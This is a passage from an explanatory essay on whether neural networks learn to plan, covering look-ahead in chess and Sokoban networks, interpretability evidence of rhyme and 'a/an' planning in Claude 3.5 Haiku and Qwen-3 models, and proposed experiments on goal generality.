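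Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' analyses on puzzles that such a network "forgets" how to solve, and attributes the failures to learned habits of play that override its look-ahead. This roughly parallels Papineau's picture of reasoning that runs alongside an older system, although in this network one training process produced both the look-ahead and the habits.

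Chess positions vary enormously, and a single bad move can lose a game, but the goal in training is always to win. Leela also learned partly from the moves its built-in search chose, so the Sokoban results are stronger evidence than Leela's look-ahead that planning can arise without a planner to learn from.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models produce text one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and they could do this without any plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling a model's unwritten processing a plan. First, an internal state must represent a later word and cause the model to produce it, which the paper calls forward planning. Second, the same state must shape the words in between so that the later word fits, which it calls backward planning. The second condition matters because a model can settle on a word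 early without preparing for it.

In the best-known example, which Hanna and Ameisen summarise, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, six tokens before the rhyme. When Lindsey and colleagues altered such features, the final word and the words leading up to it changed, so the example meets both conditions.

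*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports no sign of planning when a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B (about two billion parameters), completed the same couplet. Cues of sound and theme seemed to combine late to produce the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only because "accountant" follows. The largest model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always chose "a". When the researchers switched off features that represented the coming noun, the models made more mistakes on these cases. When they made the features five times as active in cases a model had got wrong, it did much better.

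The largest model completed couplets with a rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The model produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so there was some forward planning. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme suited that rhyme no better than its original words had. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) sets a similar causal standard for couplets. A point in the network counts as an active planning site only if inserting activity from a run with another rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme. This alone would not meet Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, which requires the model to prepare for the rhyme as well.

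Hanna and Ameisen's explanation for the weak planning is that errors do little harm in pretraining. A model predicts each token from the real text before it, whatever it predicted earlier. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text supplies "an", and the model never has to continue from its own mistake. They suggest that training a model on its own attempts, as some reinforcement learning does, would create more pressure to plan. This applies the rehearsal view to networks, but they did not test it. A direct test would give two copies of one pretrained model the same couplets, train one by prediction and the other on its own attempts, and compare how well each prepares for its rhymes.

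They also suspect that planning appears only in larger models because it is hard to learn. A model must learn to prepare for a word as well as to choose one, and it may exhaust simpler ways of improving first. This is another reason to doubt that tight limits on size favour planning. The models they studied are much smaller than the largest in use, so the rarity of planning in them is weak evidence about larger models.

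### A plan for one goal

The table compares the training conditions of the networks in which researchers have found plans. No study in the table tested whether changing the number of goals or the harm from errors affects whether planning appears.

| Network | New situations | Errors in training | Goals in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban networks | 900,000 levels | Some pushes lose the level | Always to put boxes on targets, wherever these are |
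| Leela Chess Zero | Constantly changing positions | A bad move can lose the game | Always to win |
| Language models | Very varied text | In pretraining, the real text replaces a wrong prediction | To predict text; later training may add instructions |

The Sokoban network builds routes back from whichever squares are marked as targets, and Bush and colleagues saw plans form even in levels with additional boxes and targets. The network can therefore plan for different target locations, but nothing in its training requires it to apply what it has learned about pushing boxes to another kind of goal, such as blocking a doorway. Similarly, a chess network might look seven moves ahead for a win but be unable to look two moves ahead for a way to lose its queen, even though the pieces move in the same way. Such a network resembles an animal that has only one drive and is very good at satisfying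 it.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet, it comes closer to having a goal that can be swapped for another. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the word it planned to end a line with, and the model wrote a different line to fit the new word. The goal was still only a single word, though. In Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "a" or "an" and for completing couplets, and they describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. This would be unexpected if a single store of information served any goal.

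Designers can also write the planning procedure themselves, as they did in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026). The network learned about its surroundings from random movement, as rats did in the empty maze, and could then use the researchers' planning rules to direct its behaviour towards goals. The researchers acknowledge that their work doesn't explain how animals acquired such rules.

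A better test would be to train a Sokoban network on several instructions, such as covering the targets, clearing them or blocking a doorway. During training, the network would encounter icy squares, on which a box slides until it hits something, only when told to cover the targets. The researchers would then put ice in a level where the network had to block a doorway. If it used the ice correctly on its first attempt, it would have used a fact learned while pursuing one goal to achieve another. Repeating the experiment with two, ten and fifty instructions would show whether training on more varied goals makes this more likely.

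Researchers could run a similar test on language models, which can be given a new goal in words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) already uses a suitable kind of task. It has an agent cross grids with varying start and goal squares, and tests whether a decoder can read the agent's next ten moves from its internal activity. The task would also need goals other than reaching a square. A network that failed such a test could still plan well for the one goal it was trained to pursue.
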